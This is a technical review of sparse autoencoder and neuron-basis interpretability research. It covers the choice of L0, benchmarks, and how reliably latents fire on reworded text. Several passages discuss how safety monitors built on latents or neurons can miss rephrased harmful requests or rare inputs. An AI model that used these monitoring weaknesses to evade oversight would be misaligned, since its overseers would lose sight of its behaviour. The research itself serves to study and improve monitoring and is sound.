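An L0 that is too high is also easier to correct than one that is too low. In one run on the larger model, L0 fell from 20 to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 training steps, and the SAE learned the correct concepts. In another, L0 rose from 2 to 11 over the same number of steps, and many latents were still wrong at the end. Both runs had only 5,000 further steps at 11, so longer training might have fixed some of those latents. Still, it's safer to start training with an L0 that is too high.

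Another possible remedy is to train at a low and a high L0 together. In the smaller toy model, training on a weighted sum of the two reconstruction errors recovered all the true concepts once the researchers had found a suitable weighting. The high L0 discourages mixing, while the low L0 rules out many of the false solutions that are possible when more latents can be active than are needed.

### Why a reconstruction plot can reject the right dictionary

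Researchers who propose a new SAE design usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and favor the design with the lowest curve. But in the toy model, the trained SAE had a lower error than the correct dictionary at every L0 below 11. A training method that found the correct dictionary would therefore look worse than existing methods if it were tested at an L0 of 5.

*The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a post that accompanies *Sparse but Wrong*, shows the most extreme case. With an L0 of 1, the trained latents had almost no relation to the true concepts, yet they achieved much better reconstruction than the correct dictionary.

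At an L0 of 11, the trained SAE and the correct dictionary were the same, so in this toy model the comparison misleads only below the true L0. Since nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, a researcher can't tell which part of a language model's plot to trust.

The larger synthetic benchmark *SynthSAEBench* shows a similar conflict between types of SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created activations from 16,384 known concepts, with correlations, hierarchies and superposition, and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on them. Matryoshka SAEs matched the concepts best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, had the best reconstruction but matched the concepts poorly. As superposition increased, their reconstruction improved but their latents matched the concepts less well. They reduced the error by using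 accidental overlaps between directions, without learning the concepts those directions represented.

Reconstruction still matters, because a dictionary that leaves out much of the activation can't explain it. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) call a good balance of sparsity and reconstruction necessary but not sufficient.

### Finding the elbow

If latents share parts of the same concepts, their directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measure the average similarity between decoder directions:

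c = the mean of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents i and j

The absolute value makes negative mixing count too. In the two-concept example, the pure latents are at right angles and c is 0. After each tilts by 13 degrees, they are about 63 degrees apart and c is 0.45. In the toy model with 50 concepts, c was lowest at the true L0.

The procedure for a language model is:

1. Train several SAEs with the same width and data, at values of L0 that range from clearly too low to clearly too high.
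2. Compute c for each one.
3. Plot c against L0 and find the elbow, the point just before c rises steeply as L0 falls.
4. Train k-sparse probes on SAEs near the elbow and check that they perform well there.

A single value of c means little, because real directions can't all be at right angles. Even random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017. The sweep shows whether c is higher at some values of L0 than at others.

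The average can also hide serious problems in part of a dictionary. Suppose a tenth of the latents each contain a component of 0.2 along the same unwanted concept. Only 1% of pairs consist of two affected latents, and the similarity of those pairs rises by at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so c rises by at most 0.0004. The elbow can show that mixing is widespread, but c can't be used to confirm that an individual latent is free of it.

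Training a series of SAEs takes a lot of compute. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 500 million tokens for each SAE in their main sweeps and repeated every setting three times. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise c. This worked well on toy models but required a lot of tuning on language models, because c is nearly flat above the elbow and responds slowly to changes in L0.

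### The elbow in Gemma and Llama

The main sweeps used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the elbow was at an L0 of around 200. Probes also performed best at about that L0 on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks.

Above the elbow, c had a clear minimum in Llama, as in the toy model. In Gemma, c barely changed over a long range, and its lowest value lay somewhere within that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that c is better for ruling out bad choices of the number of active latents, especially low ones, than for identifying an exact optimum.

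On layer 12 of Gemma, c was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and about 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. At high L0, JumpReLU's c rose much less than BatchTopK's, and its probes performed much better. In the toy model, JumpReLU reached almost the same L0, close to the true one, across a wide range of sparsity penalties.

Most public SAEs are much sparser than this. Most of those with an L0 listed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, had a value below 100, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the correct value for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that the newer Gemma Scope 2 collection, for Gemma 3 models, has three target ranges of about 10 to 20, 30 to 60 and 60 to 150. All are below 200, though the Gemma 2 estimate may not apply to Gemma 3.

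Following the advice would make the code longer. A passage of 100 tokens has 5,000 latent activations to examine at an L0 of 50, and 20,000 at an L0 of 200. But examples would be easier to collect at the higher L0, because the average latent in a dictionary of 32,768 would fire on 1 token in 164 instead of 1 in 655.

### What SAEBench shows across L0

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with L0 from 20 to 1,000, on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. They concluded that no L0 is best for every purpose and that 50 to 150 is a reasonable compromise.

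Their tests include RAVEL, which checks whether editing latents can change one fact without changing related ones. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) deletes a few latents to stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant clue, such as gender when identifying a profession. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes latents for one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work. The table also includes results from Chanin's 2026 audit of these tests.

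| Test | L0 that tends to score best | Finding of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | Lower | Single scores must differ by about 0.016 to be distinguishable |
| Sparse probing | Often moderate | Most reliable in a version with 113 datasets |
| SCR | Often moderate | Unreliable |
| Absorption | Higher | Not examined |
| RAVEL | Above 400 | Overall separation of facts varies little between repeated runs |
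| TPP | Above 400 | Unreliable |
| Reconstruction | Higher | Best at telling SAEs apart, though not a measure of meaning |

Even without SCR and TPP, the tests disagree. Sparse probing only weakly supports a moderate L0, because its scores fell within a narrow range and, among the SAEs with 65,000 latents, the best results with a single latent came from ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200. So the range of 50 to 150 reflects how someone weighs the different purposes, and isn't an estimate of a true L0.

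The explanation score is the hardest result to reconcile with the argument about mixing. If a low L0 damages nearly every latent, descriptions should fit worse, yet they often fit better. Mixing may be mild in language models at the L0s people use. Another possible reason is that explanation scores measure when a latent fires, while much of the damage is to its direction. A latent for French poetry whose direction subtracts a little of the Harry Potter feature may still fire on French poetry and get an excellent score. These results can't distinguish between the two possibilities, but they show that a high explanation score isn't evidence that L0 is high enough.

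### Why first letters favour a lower L0

First-letter latents in Gemma 2 2B were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 100, well below the elbow. The results conflict partly because the studies measured different things. The first-letter test treats a single latent as an on/off detector, whereas the probes near the elbow could combine up to 16 latents and use how strongly each one fired.

Chanin examined this difference with 35 synthetic SAEs of five types at seven values of L0, measuring how well the latents' directions matched the true concepts and the F1 of each latent as a detector. The directions still matched well at high L0, but on most types of SAE, F1 fell once L0 passed a clear optimum. Sparse probing results agreed better with the direction measure. A probe can set its own threshold for each latent, so it can ignore weak firings that would count as false alarms in a simple detector.

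An L0 near 200 may give good directions but too many weak firings, while an L0 of 50 may give cleaner firings but worse directions. Directions matter more for editing the model. Someone building a detector could take a latent from the SAE with the higher L0 and raise its threshold until there are few enough false alarms. Raising the threshold would not recover cases where absorption keeps the latent from firing at all.

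The same experiments show the limits of probes as a final check. With 16 latents, probes for single concepts were more than 99% accurate on almost every trained SAE. But the average similarity between latents and true concepts ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so SAEs with very different directions could get nearly the same probe score.

In *SynthSAEBench*, latents were noticeably worse detectors than probes, even with a well-chosen L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied L0 from 15 to 45 in data with 34 active concepts on average. Matryoshka SAEs reached the highest F1, about 0.88, while ordinary probes on the full activations averaged 0.974.

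### Whether a model has one true L0

In a toy model, the researcher decides how many concepts exist and when they are active. A language model may not have a definite number of active concepts. For instance, whether a very weakly active concept counts depends on a cut-off.

The correct L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 concepts in their toy model, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common concepts were active on average. In *SynthSAEBench*, where the dictionary had only a quarter as many latents as there were concepts, most SAEs did better with an L0 of 25 than with the true L0 of 34. An elbow found with 32,768 latents therefore shouldn't be used to set L0 for a million latents, where the best L0 is probably higher.

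The right L0 can also differ between latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly training inputs pointed along each decoder direction in Gemma 2 2B. Mixed latents overlap with many unrelated inputs, which spreads the values widely around zero. The spread was wide at an L0 of 10 and of 2,000, and narrow at 200. It was even narrower at 750, but a separate group of very large values appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, which may be why a high L0 harms it less.

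Inputs also differ in complexity. *SoftSAE* (2026) argues that a fixed number of active latents adds noise to simple inputs and omits structure from complex ones, and proposes an SAE that learns how many to use on each input. BatchTopK already lets the number vary somewhat between inputs.

Methods that choose L0 automatically can also arrive at very different values. One of them, Top-AFA, adds latents until their combined size is close to that of the activation. In a comparison in *ClasSAE* (2026), its L0 was about 1,184, while the researchers set most of the other SAEs to about 380. It had the best reconstruction, explaining 99.1% of the variance, but few people could read a code with over a thousand active latents per token.

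A higher L0 can also make latents less reliable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and tested whether latents still fired after a text was reworded. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but reduced the average sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497. A monitor that relies on such a latent may miss rephrased sentences, even if the latent's direction is good.

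The evidence against a very low L0 is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular higher value. An SAE on Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 20 probably has badly mixed latents, while the choice between 100 and 250 depends on the SAE's type and purpose.

People who use a public SAE can check it without training anything, because computing c requires only the decoder's weights. If the same collection has SAEs with the same type, width and layer at several values of L0, they can compute c for each. A steep drop in c from one SAE to the next less sparse one suggests that the sparser one lies below the elbow. If c barely changes, they can compare the latents they need on labelled text.

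## Testing whether a latent still fires when the wording changes

Suppose a latent fires on "How do I pick this lock?" and has the description "requests for help with breaking in". If a safety monitor relies on this latent, the latent must also fire on "What's the easiest way through this door without a key?" The usual test of a description doesn't check whether the latent still fires when a request is reworded like this.

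Sensitivity is the chance that a latent fires on new text that resembles or rewords the text it already fires on. It differs from recall, which is the share of all cases of a concept that the latent fires on. For example, a latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" can fire on every new text modelled on its examples and still miss every word starting with an upper-case "L".

### Searching ordinary text for the concept

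In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson asked Claude to rate from 0 to 10 how relevant a named concept was to a snippet of text. They then counted how many of the snippets rated 9 or 10 made the latent fire. They call the result sensitivity, but it estimates recall, because the test starts from the concept and not from the latent's own examples.

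They tested four latents that *Scaling Monosemanticity* had presented as readable, using 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each concept. These 20 million tokens contained too few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to test its latent. The other three, for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, didn't fire on most of the snippets that were clearly about their concept. For example, Claude rated a passage about molecules that stop axons from regrowing a 10 for neuroscience, but the brain science latent didn't fire on any of its tokens.

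Other latents covered some of the missing cases. One for the history of tourist attractions fired in every snippet rated 9 or 10 for that concept. Another fired close to the word "brain", often where the brain science latent didn't fire. Turner and colleagues concluded that one latent's sensitivity is a poor guide to how well the whole SAE represents a concept. But they couldn't find groups of readable latents that accounted for all the clear cases.

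A latent may score low on this test because it is unreliable or because the name people gave it is too broad. For example, a latent that responds to academic writing about minds but not to molecular biology would miss the axon passage even if it were perfectly consistent.

### Generating text like the examples

Tian and colleagues remove the second cause by leaving out the name. Their test has four steps:

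1. Search 2 million tokens for 15 passages on which the latent fires. Ten are its strongest firings, and the other five come from a random draw that favours strong ones. Each passage consists of the firing token and up to ten tokens on either side.
2. Give the passages to GPT-4.1-mini, with the firing tokens marked, and ask for new passages that share what the examples have in common and vary in the same ways.
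3. Run ten new passages through the model and its SAE.
4. Divide the number of passages on which the latent fires by ten.

In early trials, the researchers also gave the generator a written description of the latent. This made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

A latent could also fail this test because the generator missed the pattern. To check, the researchers had people who didn't know each passage's source compare 102 passages with a latent's real examples. Of these, 62 were generated passages on which the latent had not fired, 24 were real firings, and 16 were written for other latents. The raters called 79% of the passages where the latent had not fired indistinguishable from the examples, and 83% of the real firings. With only 24 real firings, a single rating changes that second figure by four points, so the two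 rates are effectively equal. The raters judged only one of the 62 passages to be unrelated.

People can only compare what they notice, though, so a latent may have low sensitivity because it tracks something subtler than readers can see in its examples. The base64 latent that turned out to respond to encoded English text would probably fail this test, because a random base64 string looks the same to a reader as encoded English. Whatever the reason, a latent with low sensitivity will not fire on some text where a person expects it to.

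The researchers applied the test to the Gemma Scope SAE with a width of 1 million and an L0 of 107. Of the latents they could test, 1,347 had an explanation score of at least 0.9. Of these well-explained latents, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Chance accounts for few of the 82, because if every latent had a true sensitivity of 0.86, roughly the average at this width, only about 10 of the 1,347 would score 0.5 or less on ten passages. Feature absorption is one possible cause of the low scores.

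Eight latents with explanation scores above 0.9 never fired on the new passages. For three of them, the cause may be the generator, which tended to start a passage with the words that should have activated the latent, leaving the model no earlier context.

Explanation scores correlated only weakly with sensitivity (0.24). Ten passages are also too few to confirm that a particular latent has high sensitivity. A latent that fires on all ten could still have a sensitivity as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a sensitivity below 95% at the same confidence level takes 59 passages without a miss.

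### Wider dictionaries and the latents left out

Tian and colleagues then compared 29 Gemma Scope SAEs. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 at a width of 65,000 and 0.85 to 0.87 at a width of 1 million, so the share of missed passages roughly doubled. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven types of SAE they tested from SAEBench.

They found that SAEs with a higher L0, meaning more active latents and less sparsity, had higher sensitivity. They describe this as sensitivity increasing with "sparsity", but they use that word for L0. The effect was small, and at the narrowest and widest settings, average sensitivity differed by only about 0.02 across all values of L0. Both trends remained when the researchers reweighted the latents so that every SAE had the same mix of activation frequencies.

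These averages leave out most latents in the wide dictionaries. To be included, a latent needed 15 passages from the 2 million tokens, which ruled out the rarest latents. It also had to fire on at least 90% of its own examples after the researchers had shortened them. Without this second requirement, a latent that failed to fire on a short new passage might only have needed more context. The filters removed 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at 1 million, mostly because of the second requirement.

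At a width of 1 million, the average sensitivity of about 0.86 covers 21% of the latents. The overall average would be 0.21 × 0.86 = 0.18 if all the others had a sensitivity of 0, and 0.97 if they all had a sensitivity of 1. The same calculation for a width of 65,000 gives a range of 0.46 to 0.97. The decline with width is well supported for fairly simple latents that fire on short passages, but it could be larger or smaller for the dictionary as a whole.

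### How many latents change with the wording

Other studies look at every latent that is active on a text. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) used Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, to separate the choice of words from their spelling. The same sentence written in the two alphabets activated more similar sets of latents than two different wordings of that sentence in one alphabet did, even though the alphabets share no tokens.

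*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) measures the overlap between the latents active on two texts as the number active on both divided by the number active on either. For the same sentence in Serbian and Russian, written in the same script, the overlap in Gemma 3 27B averaged 0.50. If both versions activate the same number of latents, an overlap of 0.50 means that a third of the latents active on the Serbian sentence are inactive on the Russian one.

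Adding even one word to a phrase can turn off many latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* compares phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel", looking only at the latents active on the noun. Adding one to five adjectives typically turned off 20% to 60% of these latents, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The first adjective usually had the largest effect, and in deeper layers it alone turned off about half.

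Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, lost latents to a similar extent, so absorption is probably not the main cause. In the smallest Gemma model, the researchers examined the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers. About 80% of these scored close to their threshold on the noun, and few had strongly negative scores. The researchers warn that their results may not carry over to paraphrases.

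### Paraphrases and the crowded cutoff

Huang and colleagues tested whether latents stay active when a text is paraphrased. They had GPT-4o reword short web texts and checked by hand that each paraphrase kept the meaning. They then averaged the activations of each text's tokens into one vector and ran it through the SAE. A latent counted as stable if it was active on both the original and the paraphrase.

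They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small with three widths, from 3,072 to 12,288, and three values of k. The average sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.645 at a k of 32 to 0.591 at 64 and 0.497 at 128. Width made little difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589.

The researchers blame the cutoff, since a latent can drop out of the top k when others overtake it. Scores are closer together further down the ranking. The last selected latent and the first rejected one had scores less than 0.01 apart on 10% of texts at a k of 32, 27% at 64 and 54% at 128. When scores are this close, a slight change in wording can swap the two.

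A latent's margin is the distance between its score and the cutoff. The researchers sorted the selected latents into eight equal groups by margin. After paraphrasing, 94% of the latents in the group nearest the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the farthest group. Given one latent that dropped out and one that stayed, the one that dropped out had the smaller margin 73% of the time. In six other layers of GPT-2, this figure ranged from 75% to 85%.

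How far a latent's activation is above the threshold also matters in JumpReLU SAEs, where each latent has its own threshold. In one such SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 62% of the firings nearest a latent's threshold disappeared after the text was paraphrased, compared with 1.5% of those farthest from it.

Crowding is only part of the explanation. At a high k, the last selected latents often have negative scores, which TopK SAEs of this kind set to zero, so a latent can be selected without firing. On such texts, a weak latent stops firing when its own score drops below zero, whether or not a competitor overtakes it. The eight groups also seem to include latents that were selected without firing, since their sizes add up to almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 text pairs. This may make the trend look steeper than it is for latents that fired.

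Reducing the crowding didn't help either. With a training penalty that pushed scores apart at the cutoff, the share of texts with a gap below 0.01 fell from 54% to 27%, but the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.585 to 0.428 and the reconstruction error quadrupled.

### A repair that keeps the ranking stable

The repair that Huang and colleagues propose, pairwise rank stabilization, trains the SAE on pairs of texts as well as on ordinary activations. For each latent that is active on the original text, it adds the penalty

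max(0, 0.01 − (a − B))

Here a is the latent's score on the paraphrase, and B is a weighted average of the eight scores just below the cutoff, with higher scores weighted more. If a is 0.50 and B is 0.60, the penalty is 0.11, and it falls to zero once a reaches 0.61. The penalty is meant only to keep the same latents above the cutoff, not to move scores away from it.

The researchers chose the settings on one set of paraphrases and then tested them on 856 new texts. On these, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, while the reconstruction error grew by only 1%.

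Part of this gain may come from latents firing more readily on any text. In a related comparison, the share of rare latents that stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose from 69% to 76%. But the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text also rose, from 45% to 51%, so the gap barely changed. A monitor built on the repaired latents might catch more rewordings but also raise more false alarms.

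The same penalty had little effect on other models, raising sensitivity by 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and lowering it by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B.

### Why the two studies disagree about L0

Sensitivity rose slightly as L0 increased in one study and fell substantially in the other. The studies also differ in almost every other respect.

| | Tian and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
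| Model | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 small |
| SAE type | JumpReLU | TopK |
| Width | 65,000 to 1 million | 3,072 to 12,288 |
| Active latents | About 20 to 200 | At most 32 to 128 |
| Test text | New passages like the examples | Paraphrases |
| Starting examples | Mostly the strongest firings | All firings |
| What the SAE reads | Each token | The average over a text |
| Latents tested | At least 15 firings in 2 million tokens | Active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens |
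| Effect of higher L0 | Slightly higher sensitivity | Lower sensitivity |

Tian and colleagues saw sensitivity generally rise with L0 in the SAEBench collection as well, though the results were noisy. That collection includes TopK SAEs, so the type of SAE may not be the explanation, even though only TopK makes latents compete for a fixed number of places.

The two studies also define rare latents differently. In the SAEs with a width of 12,288 and a k of 128, Huang and colleagues counted 2,599 latents as rare. Almost three quarters of the live latents fired even less often and weren't included in the averages. Even the least frequent latents counted as rare in the GPT-2 study fire about 50 times as often as the average latent in the Gemma Scope SAE with a width of 1 million. The GPT-2 study is therefore weak evidence about the latents that people usually worry are too rare to explain.

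The choice of test text strongly affects the scores. The same unrepaired GPT-2 SAEs had a rare-latent sensitivity of 0.585 on one set of paraphrases and 0.467 on the other, a difference almost as large as the effect of quadrupling k. Averaging the tokens may also affect the scores, because these SAEs were trained on single tokens. Latents that fire on at most 5% of tokens should seldom be active on an unrelated text, yet 45% of them were. The averaged vectors may activate a different mix of latents than individual tokens do.

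The studies may also conflict partly because they count different firings, though this is an inference that neither study tests. Suppose a latent scores 5, 3, 1.5 and 1.2 on four texts, and rewording a text changes its score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. If raising L0 lowers the cutoff from 2 to 1, the latent fires on all four texts instead of two.

| Score on the original | Chance of firing again, cutoff at 2 | Chance of firing again, cutoff at 1 |
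|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93% | 98% |
| 3 | 69% | 84% |
| 1.5 | Not active | 60% |
| 1.2 | Not active | 54% |
| Average over firings | 81% | 74% |

The original firings have all become more reliable, but the average has dropped because it now includes two weak new ones. A test that starts from the strongest firings, like the one on Gemma, would show an improvement from 93% to 98%, while one that counts every firing, like the one on GPT-2, would show a decline from 81% to 74%.

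If this is right, a higher L0 does no harm to someone who needs only the strong firings and can ignore the weak ones. Lowering L0 would raise the average mainly by removing weak firings, and could also cause concepts to mix more.

The disagreement about width may be smaller than it looks. The GPT-2 study stopped at a width of 12,288, far below the narrowest SAE in the Gemma Scope comparison. When Huang and colleagues widened an SAE on Gemma 2 9B from 16,384 to 65,536 latents with k fixed at 64, rare-latent sensitivity fell from 0.672 to 0.647, which matches the direction Tian and colleagues found.

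### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could separate these explanations by training TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of the same width on one model, each at several values of L0, and running both tests on every SAE. They would measure activations on the paraphrases token by token as well as averaged, and report sensitivity separately for strong and weak firings and for each range of activation frequency.

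If the strength of the firings explains the conflict, sensitivity should rise with L0 for the strongest firings and fall on average over all firings, in both types of SAE and on both kinds of text. If competition at the cutoff explains it, even strong firings should become less reliable in TopK SAEs but not in JumpReLU SAEs. If the direction of the trend depends on the test text or on averaging the tokens, the conflict comes from the measurements.

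An easier first version could use Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, where the true concepts are known. Researchers could keep one concept active, redraw all the others and check whether the latent for that concept still fires. Synthetic data has no wording to change, so this would test how firing strength and SAE type affect the result, but not how paraphrases differ from generated text.

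## Using the model's own neurons in place of a learned dictionary

Width and L0 are settings of an SAE, not of the model it describes. In 2026, several groups argued that researchers can avoid choosing these settings by studying the model's own neurons, which most of the field had abandoned as too polysemantic. Extracting the neurons requires no training, and there is no reconstruction error because the model computes with them directly.

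### What a neuron reads and writes

Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The neurons are the units in the middle of the MLP. A neuron with activation a adds a × w to the residual stream, the running total of what the layers have computed so far, where w is a fixed vector for that neuron. In recent models a can be negative, and the neuron then adds a vector in the direction −w, so researchers often describe the two signs, or poles, separately.

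If nothing forced an SAE to be sparse, it could learn a dictionary with two latents per neuron, one for the neuron's positive activations and one for its negative activations. That dictionary is useless only if people can't interpret the neurons.

Earlier comparisons may have underrated neurons by measuring the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already added together, instead of the neurons' activations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" over "is" after "The parents", with every other unit fixed at its average value. The set was about 100 times smaller when they used activations instead of MLP outputs. With a better method of estimating each unit's effect, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, which made them about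 as sparse as SAE latents on this task.

### The argument that networks are already clean

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made the broadest case in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. If superposition caused polysemantic neurons, a network with too few neurons would combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Cammarata tested this on InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer seemed to have almost no readable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

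Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together. This history explains the mixture, but a monitor can't use it to determine which of the three made the neuron fire.

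In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% aren't yet understood. By contrast, when Bricken and colleagues rated neurons for interpretability in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14. Better tools and newer models may explain much of the change, but Cammarata says the 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job and how many weak firings the count includes.

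### Goodfire's measurements

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), Goodfire's companion study to the essay, measured neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most neurons in this mixture-of-experts model belong to small groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

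The researchers then grouped each neuron's firings by which neurons drove them and which later neurons they affected, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. Texts that look different can activate the same mode, so this grouping doesn't measure whether the texts look alike.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron after running experiments on it, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

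- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the comparison was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong firings token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the removed neuron recovered 73% of the damage that such a simulation could at best repair.
- The agents wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

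The 73% is a share of the damage that the best possible simulation could repair, not of all the damage. If that simulation could repair 80% of the damage, for example, the descriptions would recover 0.73 × 0.80 ≈ 58% of all the damage.

The last test suggests a way around the shortage of examples for rare units. Instead of searching billions of tokens, a researcher can write text that should make a neuron fire and check whether it does, but the researcher must first have a hypothesis about what the neuron responds to.

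### Reading a neuron by what it adds

A neuron that fires on unrelated texts may still have the same effect on the model's output each time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on another about who wrote the Gospel of John. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

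Shone and Dunlap read what a neuron adds using the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates which concepts a vector inside a model prepares that model to put into words. To check their readings, Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved the neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

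This is strong evidence against one kind of polysemanticity, but the 1% figure counts only simultaneous contributions. The "John" neuron passes because it contributes one concept to two unrelated facts. If someone used it to detect password cracking, it would also fire on Bible study. Shone and Dunlap therefore consider both what makes neurons fire and what they add when choosing which ones to test as detectors of harmful text in *Part 2* (2026).

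The result also depends on the lens. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for October 2026, the J-lens averages over many positions in text, some of which add enough noise to corrupt the average. A corrected version recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

A vector's effect can also change with the strength at which it is added. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt searched for such a vector on purpose and didn't study neurons, so ordinary neurons may rarely behave this way. Still, a label for w may not hold at every activation strength.

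### The cutoff takes the place of L0

Reading neurons removes the need to set L0 before training, but someone still has to decide how many active neurons to read. Goodfire's test used at most the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, per layer and per token. That limit is higher than the L0 of about 200 at which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the elbow in smaller models.

The true number is higher, as inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Goodfire left one expert untouched, the shared expert, which is active on every token. It has 512 neurons, so the share that the model kept was

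(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) = 18%

If all these neurons are ranked together, keeping the rise in loss within the same 2.9% requires 12% of them, or about 550 per layer.

inneratom-ai applied that limit to 23 open models. In each family of ordinary models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
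|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. An SAE with an L0 of 200 on each of the largest model's 62 layers would give 12,400 active latents per token, compared with 286,000 neurons. This comparison favors the SAEs, because replacing every layer with a reconstruction would probably raise the loss by far more than 2.9%. Even so, 286,000 descriptions are too many for a person to read to understand one token.

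The choice of granularity still has to be made when designing the model. Cammarata's car neuron split into neurons for specific cars when the network grew, much as latents split in a wider dictionary. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect size to matter. It proves that, for data with few concepts present at a time, the best code aligns single neurons with concepts when activations can't be negative, but spreads each concept over several neurons when there are too few.

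Designers can also build sparsity into the model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests a model that lets only the top k neurons fire. Descriptions of 100 random neurons predicted when they fired with 86.6% accuracy, a 43% relative improvement over an ordinary model with the same loss. This implies that the ordinary model scored about 61%, where guessing gives 50%. The gain is large, but designers have to choose k, and researchers studying an existing model can't change it.

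### Weak firings and rare roles

Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on that firing and the more precisely a description fits it. Weak firings cover a broader range of things. In Cammarata's examples, a neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and on people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. In small samples of strong firings, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures.

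Ignoring weak firings is reasonable if the model barely uses them. The 2.9% rise in loss seems to show this, but it is an average over tokens and could hide a large effect on a few of them. If the removed activations mattered on only 1 token in 100, and those tokens normally had average loss, their loss would have to almost quadruple to raise the overall loss by 2.9%. A safety monitor may be meant to detect that kind of rare text.

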